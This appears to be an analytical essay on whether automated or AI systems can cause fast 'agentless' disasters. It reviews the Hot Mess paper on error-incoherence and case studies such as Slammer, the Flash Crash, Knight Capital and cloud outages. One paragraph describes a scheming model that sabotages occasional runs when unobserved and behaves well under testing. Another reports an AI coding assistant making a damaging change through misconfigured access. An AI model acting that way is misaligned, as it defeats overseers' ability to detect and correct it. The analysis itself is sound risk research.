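Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. At 0, a model makes the same mistake every time, while at 1 its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automated checks each attempt passed. Suppose a model passes one check 90% of the time, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.9, so bias² is 0.01. The variance is 0.09 and the total error is 0.10, so the error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. With a single check, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so rare failures count as incoherent whatever caused them. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a different formula based on the probabilities the model assigns to each answer,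 although the researchers report similar patterns with other versions.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The work dates from summer 2025, so these models are well behind the best current ones.

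Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or with the number of actions, in every setting. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, but longer attempts at the same question also had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their average accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

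The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, entities that one group of people ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by another group.

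Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, in inverse proportion to their number. That is little help to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. That disaster would be agentless but not strictly agentless, because the AI was pursuing a goal, though unreliably. They add that an AI trained on a badly chosen goal may still pursue it consistently. Their experiments could not show how often this happens, because the tasks had clear right answers.

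### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

The commenter RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. By the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent. He saw no reason to expect that a model of the second kind would not pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also thought the paper was selective in which results on model size it emphasised, noting that in another model family, Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

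In a reply posted on their behalf, the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. They revised the paper and the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the five authors, apologised for the blog post but defended the paper. He said that the effect of task length was extremely robust, and that the results on size showed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. He would also prefer a model whose errors are mostly variance, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next.

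Even the greater variation in longer attempts may come from the questions, whichever model is answering. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. This could reasonably explain the multiple-choice results, but it applies less directly to the programming tasks, where attempts with more actions were also less consistent.

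The most important disagreement here is over deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well until they can safely do otherwise. RobertM complained that the paper all but assumes them away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true of a schemer that acts on every run. But suppose a model sabotages one run in a hundred, choosing times when nobody seems to be watching. Scored like the programming checks, its error-incoherence would be 0.99, even though every act of sabotage was planned. If it behaved well throughout the tests, there would be no sabotage to score.

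Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a skilled player can also look incoherent. The measure shows how much a system's failures vary between runs. To learn whether a particular failure served a goal, an assessor still has to change what the failure would achieve and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

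## How to tell whether harm will outrun the response

Whether people can stop a harmful process in time depends on how much each step adds to the harm, how long a step takes, and how quickly people or automatic devices can act. An assessor can estimate all three without deciding what the system is trying to do, and knowing whether it has a goal doesn't replace these estimates.

### Reactions that cause further reactions

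Suppose that a large sale lowers a share price by 2.6%. That is the fall that Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, produced by selling 120,000 shares in a simulated market. Suppose also that trading programs react to each fall by selling enough to cause another one half as large. The loop gain is then 0.5, and the falls are 2.6%, 1.3%, 0.65% and so on. If s is the initial shock and g is the gain, the total is

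s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

The total fall is 5.2% at a gain of 0.5 and 13% at a gain of 0.8. At 0.8, the falls add up to five times the original shock, even though each is smaller than the one before. Small errors in estimating the gain matter more as it approaches 1. The total doubles from 26% at 0.90 to 52% at 0.95.

At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The fall continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers who think the shares have become cheap.

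The gain can also change during the event. In Wang and Saxena's market model, a sale of a given size moves the price up to five times as far when prices are volatile. The model includes this effect because buyers and sellers became scarce under those conditions in 2010. A gain measured on a calm day may therefore be much too low for a crash.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure a related quantity for a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index from 1998 to 2010. They used a model in which each price change can trigger others. Their "branching ratio", n, is the average number of further changes that one change triggers directly. A change caused by outside news leads to n/(1 − n) further changes on average, so n is also the share of all price changes that the market generates internally. They found that n rose from about 0.3 in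 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which means that by the end of the period each change caused by outside news led to more than two further changes on average.

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) disputes the rise. Filimonov and Sornette had fitted their model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, but the 2013 paper found that n was stable and equal to 1 over longer periods. In *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), Hardiman and Bouchaud devised a simpler estimate that could reproduce the original results, but they concluded that such measurements must account for the time scale. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), their method also confirmed a stable value close to 1.

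Using n as a warning gauge is hard because changing the time window can turn a comfortable margin into none. The measure also counts price changes in both directions, whatever their size, so a value near 1 does not mean a crash is about to happen.

### Harm that spreads by copying

For a disease or a computer virus, the equivalent of loop gain is the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. An epidemic tends to grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1 (King, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2026, *Microbial Primer*). R₀ is the value of R at the start, when everyone is still susceptible.

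R does not determine speed by itself. If each round of spread takes a time T, the number of new cases doubles in roughly

T × ln 2 / ln R

With R at 1.5, that is 1.7 rounds, or about 41 hours if a round lasts a day and less than two seconds if a round lasts a second.

King and colleagues illustrate doubling with an empty Olympic swimming pool. Someone puts in one drop of water and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes. At five minutes it is only about 1.5% full, so a lifeguard who looked in then might reasonably think there was plenty of time.

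Even with R above 1, a single case may not start an outbreak. Suppose that the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1.5. The first case causes no others with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. Some chains of infection last a little longer and then die out. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, describe how to calculate the total probability of extinction, q. The chain dies out only if the chains started by all of the first case's new cases die out too, so

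q = e^(−1.5(1 − q))

The smallest solution is about 0.42, so one case has about a 58% chance of starting an outbreak. With three independent first cases the chance is 93%.

An outbreak is much less likely if a few people cause most of the infections. If each case infects 3 others on average, a Poisson model gives an outbreak 94% of the time. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts the figure at only 24% for the same average when spread is about as uneven as researchers estimated for the first SARS virus. However, in the simulations in *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor*, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus was unlikely to die out by chance once there were roughly 100 cases.

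The fact that a disease has died out after past introductions is weak evidence of safety. If each introduction has a 24% chance of starting an epidemic, about three out of four will die out even though the disease is capable of causing one. A fault in widely used software may also appear in thousands of places at once, which makes it unlikely to die out early by chance.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread among computers running Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its spread from traffic reaching the parts of the internet they monitored. They reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. In a separate report, *The Spread of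 the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), they estimated that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds.

The program ran a short loop that picked an internet address at random, sent a copy of itself there in a single packet, and moved on without waiting for a reply. Early on, each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 57,000 would reach one of them. At that rate each copy would infect another machine every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every ten seconds. This rough calculation comes close to the measured rate without any assumption about the worm's goals.

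Slammer had no goal and could not adapt. It would have sent the same packets even if every machine had been immune. Mistakes in its random-number code kept many copies from ever trying large parts of the internet, and no copy could detect or correct the problem. A person wrote the worm, so the outbreak was not necessarily an agentless disaster, but it is good evidence that software without a goal can spread too fast for people to stop.

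At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The real spread was slower, partly because more and more attempts went to machines that already had the worm. In the standard model of such growth, this would delay the 90% mark only to about 2 minutes 45 seconds. Congestion probably caused more of the delay. After about three minutes the copies were making more than 55 million attempts a second between them, and many networks had no capacity left to carry more. (Ten minutes is an upper limit for the 90% mark, because the researchers couldn't count infections precisely in the first few minutes.)

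To respond, people had to notice the traffic, identify it, and reconfigure their routers and firewalls. Many sites did so within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick. Their filters reduced the congestion but did not limit infections, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. An hour is long enough for more than 400 doublings at Slammer's early rate, and Slammer needed only about 16 to reach those machines. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay would have let it roughly triple.

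While growth continues at a steady rate, the time that people have after noticing a problem is

t = d × log₂(L/N)

where d is the doubling time, N is the size of the problem when they notice it, and L is the largest size they can accept. If someone had noticed Slammer at 75 machines and wanted to stop it before 75,000, they would have had 85 seconds. Noticing it at a tenth of that size would have given them only another 28 seconds. At such speeds, better monitoring is of little use unless it triggers an automatic response, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms had to be automated. Prevention was also possible, since Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public.

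Slammer was at least easy to notice, because it kept spreading. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack.

### Complexity and tight coupling

Slammer was simple enough for experts to understand quickly. But in many industrial accidents, operators run out of time because they can't tell what is going wrong. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow, whose idea of tight coupling Critch borrowed, developed normal accident theory to explain such cases.

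*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes Perrow's other main concept, interactive complexity, as the potential for parts of a system to interact in unplanned ways that people can't see or can't immediately understand. People need more time to respond when a system is complex, but they have less when it is also tightly coupled, because trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest.

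According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at Three Mile Island, one of them a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of these failures on its own, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and they made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

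Some systems have only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers may understand a failure and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it usually has time to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that people should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (back-up parts and extra safety devices). They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

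But engineers can loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues point out that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, an interrupt can halt a process before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

### Why most unplanned processes stop

Even a process that moves faster than people can respond usually ends before it becomes a catastrophe, partly because it runs out of targets. In simple models, an epidemic starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, though some people still catch the disease after that. The threshold is a third if R₀ is 1.5, but around 95% for measles. This limit therefore offers little protection if almost everything is vulnerable, as may be the case when most organisations run the same software.

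Some processes also damage whatever carries them. The Slammer worm congested the networks it was using to spread, which slowed its growth. A planner might have kept the traffic down to avoid this. But the congestion also caused much of the harm, including cash-machine failures and problems at an emergency call centre, so a process can limit its own growth and still do damage.

An interrupt, such as a trading pause, can break the loop, but a badly designed one can make it worse. In one of Wang and Saxena's simulations, a rule sold an investor's shares once the loss reached 3%. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half because each round of forced sales triggered the next. A rule that only stopped the losing program from trading avoided this.

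The harm may also be reversible. Slammer did not destroy the data on the machines it infected, but Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied the worm, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased the machines' hard drives. The damage was limited because the worm's author had left out code to do this, and a destructive version would have been no easier to stop.

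Large-scale irreversible harm usually requires several conditions at once. A gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a large population nearby with no warning. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that it is very hard to have a catastrophe.

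That conclusion is plausible, but 17 releases is a small sample. Even if each had a 16% chance of becoming another Bhopal, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. The entry also counts accidents that kill hundreds of people as catastrophes. Much larger ones should be rarer still, but we can't tell how much rarer from these figures.

### Two exceptions

Something that copies itself may evolve to spread more easily. If R is below 1, each case that arrives from outside leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, before the chain dies out. At an R of 0.9 that average is ten, and each case is a chance for a mutation that raises R above 1.

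The live virus in the oral polio vaccine, for example, is designed to spread too poorly to sustain itself, but *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that it can evolve to spread better. In a simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution*, a disease that started with an R₀ of 0.25 almost died out before it mutated and caused a pandemic. The simulation used a mutation rate 100 times higher than the paper's first scenario, so it shows that such an escape is possible but not that it is common.

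New viruses extremely rarely become highly transmissible between people, according to *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics*. Evolution can also limit a virus's spread. In *Evolution of pathogens towards low R0 in heterogeneous populations*, Kao (2006) applied a model to HIV. Strains in the model could evolve towards a lower R₀ and even die out, because a strain that exploits people with many contacts uses up the susceptible people around it more quickly.

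Evolution matters most once people start to defend themselves, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Copies of the Slammer worm did not evolve, so a filter for one easily recognised kind of packet worked against all of them.

The other exception is a single step that nobody can undo, such as launching a missile. If the initial shock s is already catastrophic, the loop gain g is irrelevant, because s/(1 − g) still equals s when g is zero. People can then prevent the harm only by acting before the step. Wang and Saxena assess the danger of using AI agents in seven fields, including trading, healthcare and law, and they consider irreversible actions separately from harm that arrives faster than anyone can review it. An AI agent that takes a day to decide could still do something irreversible.

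### What to estimate

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harm | Find the worst thing a single action could do, and how many places it could happen at once | Assuming that harm always starts small |
| Loop gain or reproduction number | Count the further events that each event triggers, preferably in a test under stress | Using figures from a calm period |
| Doubling time | Time one round of the process in logs or in an isolated copy | Judging speed by how large the problem is now |
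| Upper limit | Count the systems that share the weakness, and what depends on them | Counting only the systems already affected |
| Response time | Run a drill from the first sign of trouble until the remedy takes effect | Leaving out the time needed to notice and diagnose the fault |
| Reversibility | Try restoring the system, and list the losses that restoring it would not repair | Assuming that switching the system off repairs the damage |
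| Capacity to change | Check whether copies vary and pass their differences on | Relying on a defence that worked against the first version |

Suppose the ordering systems at a group of hospitals start cancelling one another's drug orders by mistake. The number of cancellations doubles every 20 minutes. Staff notice when there have been 50, and patients will start to go without essential drugs at about 50,000. That leaves ten doublings, or 200 minutes. If the staff need four hours to find the fault and stop it, they will be too late. If the number doubles every 30 minutes instead, they have five hours and will probably manage it. An automatic cap on cancellations could protect the patients in both cases, because it would work even before anyone found the fault.

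## Crashes and outages caused by interacting programs

Regulators or the companies involved have published almost second-by-second accounts of a few failures of automated systems. These accounts make it possible to check which of the five requirements for a fast catastrophe can be met by ordinary programs without a planner.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces that day's crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Traders had been nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

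At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The press widely identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Waddell said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, for which the company used human traders and programs that took account of price, took more than five hours.

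High-frequency trading firms probably bought many of the first contracts. Their programs buy and sell within seconds and are designed to hold very few contracts at a time. By 2:41 the firms had built up about 3,300 contracts and began to sell them, often to one another. The price fell by about 3% in the next three minutes. This reselling counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this feedback loop as the source of the crash.

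A rough model shows how the volume rule could amplify selling. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the original sale. Each sale then leads the program to sell another 0.09k contracts in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09k. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45, and the program sells nearly twice as fast as it would if its own sales added nothing to the volume. If k reaches 12, the gain exceeds 1, and each minute's sales lead to larger sales in the next. Real trading was more complicated because other programs were also reacting to the price, but the model shows why a rule that looks cautious on a normal day can become dangerous when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

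The worst seconds of the crash came just after 2:45. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The chairman of CME Group, which runs the market, told the US Senate that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts (Duffy 2010). At about $55,000 each, those contracts were worth roughly as much as all the remaining buy orders.

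That drop activated a safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1056.50, and the price then rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group. It rose even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The fall had already spread to shares. Traders who profit from small price differences between markets were buying the cheap E-minis and selling shares against them. As share prices dropped, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms then stopped trading altogether. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price reached "stub quotes", which are offers that traders post far from the market price and never expect anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

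By about 3:00 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at bad prices stood. For example, the rule did not cover an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price.

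### The argument over causes

The regulators' staff treated the fund's sale as the trigger, but the sale alone does not explain why the market was so fragile. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to the bad economic news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale began, and to how traders spread the disruption from one market to the next.

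High-frequency firms attracted much of the blame. Trading records that identify the account behind each trade show that these firms behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. They usually held contracts only briefly, and they worsened the fall by continuing to do so when there was far more selling than they could absorb.

Others blame fragmentation, the division of US share trading among many exchanges. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a falling share while its competitors kept trading as usual. Orders could then go to exchanges with even fewer buyers. Fragmentation may explain some of the absurd share prices, but it is a less convincing explanation of the E-mini's fall, because the E-mini traded on one exchange.

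In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash through spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year. However, his program had stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and evidence from the full order book suggests that the market conditions and the fund's sale could have caused the crash without him.

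These explanations are mostly compatible, since a fragile market, a large sale and an amplifying loop could all have been necessary. None of them requires anyone to have planned the crash. A spoofer wants to move prices a little and trade at a profit, so even if Sarao contributed, the crash was still an agentless disaster. It is harder to say whether it was strictly agentless, because although the volume rule had no goal, some of the high-frequency programs may have changed their behaviour whenever it stopped making money.

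### Knight Capital

Two years later, a mistake by a single company, Knight Capital, caused a different kind of failure. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router came to send millions of unwanted orders.

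Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. While in use, Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 the company prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

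When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the signal activated the old code on that server. The code had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' requests were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. After 45 minutes, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

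Knight's staff had several chances to stop this sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account whose $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

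Unlike the Flash Crash, this event did not depend on an amplifying loop. Power Peg would have kept trading whether or not prices changed, because it lacked the feedback that should have stopped it. This affects estimates of how much time people have, since a process that repeats at a steady rate gives no sudden acceleration to watch for but can still do enormous damage if each repetition loses money and there are a thousand or more a second.

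The law already required an interrupt. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to keep erroneous orders out of the market, including orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies, but not for the router. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems used test data as real prices. The company fixed that system without considering whether others needed similar protection. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

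### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its maintenance programs interfered with each other, and services in its northern Virginia region failed for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in unusual detail.

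DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs look up its address in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly made lists of the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. (It was not a planner in the sense used here.) Another program, the DNS Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS ran three copies of it in case one failed.

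Each Enactor checked only once, before starting work, that its list was newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor was unusually delayed. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and a faster Enactor installed one of them and started deleting old lists. Just then the slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one. The faster Enactor's clean-up process then deleted that list because it was so old. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any server, and the inconsistent records prevented every Enactor from installing another list.

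Both Enactors had followed their instructions. The redundancy that protected AWS from the failure of a single Enactor also made this conflict possible. Perrow's supporters and critics would both expect redundancy to have this kind of effect.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but services in the region did not recover fully until 2:20 that afternoon. More than four-fifths of the outage came after the engineers had repaired the original fault.

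Further failures prolonged the AWS outage after its database, DynamoDB, recovered. AWS manages its physical servers through "leases" that it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so many leases expired while the database was down. When it came back, the management system tried to re-establish so many leases at once that each attempt timed out before it could finish, and the failed attempts went back into the queue. Suppose such a system can complete 1,000 renewals a minute and each attempt times out after five minutes. It can work on 4,000 at once and finish them all in four minutes. If it divides its effort equally among 20,000, they need 20 minutes, so they all time out.

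AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines. By 5:28 the system had restored every lease.

New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog of network updates left many of them without working connections. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among machines and remove any that fail health checks. Because of the backlog, the checks kept failing and then succeeding, so the load balancers repeatedly removed working machines and brought them back. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic safety measure that took even more capacity out of service. Engineers turned that measure off at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy machines returned to service.

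People calling organisations that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, and AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. But virtual machines that were already running stayed up, so the failure mostly blocked new activity.

### The outages of November 2026

A year later, several large failures occurred within days of one another. In the best-documented, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary findings. The networking servers had contained a defect since July. It caused no noticeable problems until a routine transfer of Teams traffic increased the load while about 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for another reason. As servers stopped responding, their traffic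 moved to the others, and more than 80% eventually became unresponsive.

If a fraction f of the servers fails and the rest take over all the traffic, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its usual load. That is 1.16 times the usual load if 14% fail, double if 50% fail, and five times if 80% fail. Redirecting traffic therefore works well when a few servers fail, but it can spread a larger failure by overloading the remaining servers.

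The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. During work that included installing a new router in Arkansas, its old communications equipment had become unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Engineers stabilized the network by blocking two sites. The FAA counted about 12,500 cancelled flights that day, and *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) puts the total above 18,000. Grounding the aircraft was expensive, but it delayed passengers instead of exposing them to possible danger.

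Microsoft and the FAA both reported no sign that AI had caused their failures. Some observers were not satisfied, partly because banks, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages within days. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the security researcher Herbert Lin said it was very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but that nobody could rule it out. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI might have contributed less directly, by finding security flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many systems at once. That pressure could cause a cluster of accidents that nobody planned. This explanation is plausible, but the published findings don't establish it for Microsoft, whose defect was four months old, or for the FAA, whose trouble appeared during an equipment upgrade.

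Similar confusion can affect engineers during an outage. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, distributed an oversized configuration file that crashed its own machines. A database generated the file every five minutes. An update was spreading unevenly through that database, so some runs produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern resembled an opponent changing tactics, and according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*, the company's staff at first suspected an attack.

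The evidence of AI involvement is better for a smaller AWS outage in December 2025, which lasted about 13 hours. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding assistant, change a system that customers used. AWS blamed misconfigured access controls, according to domain-b's *Amazon cloud faces scrutiny after report links December outages to AI*. Both explanations could be true, since misconfigured controls could have let Kiro make a damaging change. Nothing in either account suggests that Kiro intended an outage.

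### Trading pauses and what they miss

After the Flash Crash, US regulators and exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the limit up-limit down system, which they phased in from 2013, a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is normally 5% either way. If the average is $100, nobody can buy or sell below $95. If the lowest price a seller will accept falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The pause gives buyers time to return, and trading then resumes with an auction.

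This would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, but it has gaps. The band moves with the average, so a share falling steadily by 1% a minute might lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching the limit. The pause can also fail to start in a faster crash. When Wang and Saxena tested the effect of a fake headline on simulated markets with AI traders, the pause did not start in any of 300 runs.

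A separate circuit breaker stops trading across the whole US share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. In *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchanges and industry advisers reviewed the four such halts of March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. Investors were reacting to a real emergency, and the halts gave them time to think but did not remove their reason for selling.

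Pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Traders had trouble valuing a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, so a pause in those shares could keep buyers away from the fund. A similar problem arose in the 2010 crash, when firms in the share market paused their own systems separately and each one that stopped left fewer buyers for the rest. The five-second halt in E-minis, by contrast, applied to everyone at once and gave buyers a chance to come back, and CME Group (2010) credits it with starting the recovery.

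A price limit would have been poor protection against Knight's error. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of their trading. Knight was losing money because it held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want, and it could have lost a lot without moving prices far, so it needed an interrupt based on a count of its own orders.

### How the cases score

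| Case | Trigger | Amplification | Reach | Persistence | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A large sale in a nervous market | High: selling raised volume, which led to more selling | Medium: futures and shares, but no physical systems | Low: minutes | Low: most prices recovered |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | High: thousands of trades per order, without a loop | Low: mainly one firm | Low: 45 minutes | Medium: the firm could not recover its money |
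| AWS, 2025 | A conflict between two copies of a program | Medium: retries and false health alarms | High: many services that relied on one region | Medium: over 14 hours | Low: AWS restored service |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Extra traffic that exposed a defect | High: failed servers passed their load to others | High: worldwide, including hospital email | Medium: about a day | Low: Microsoft restored service |
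| FAA, 2026 | Instability during an equipment upgrade | Medium: a flood of connection attempts | High: departures across a whole country | Low: hours, with delays for days | Low: flights resumed |

Triggers were common. The AWS conflict and the Microsoft defect needed unusual timing, but large organisations run so many programs that unlikely combinations will sometimes occur. Amplification was also common and took several forms. Reach depended on how many people relied on a service, and its operators had deliberately built up that reliance over years. These cases therefore weaken the claim that a planner is needed to supply the trigger, amplification and reach. They give much less support to the idea that accidents can make the damage permanent.

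### What would have had to differ

The Flash Crash would have been more serious if it had started just before the market closed. Prices hit their lowest point with 75 minutes of trading left, which gave them time to recover before the end of the day. With less time, some firms might have had to sell other assets overnight to cover their losses, and the fall might have spread abroad. But even a much larger crash would kill many people only after it closed banks, stopped payments and interrupted supplies of food or fuel. A catastrophe that began with a crash would therefore probably take weeks to develop, and central banks can lend money or suspend trading in the meantime.

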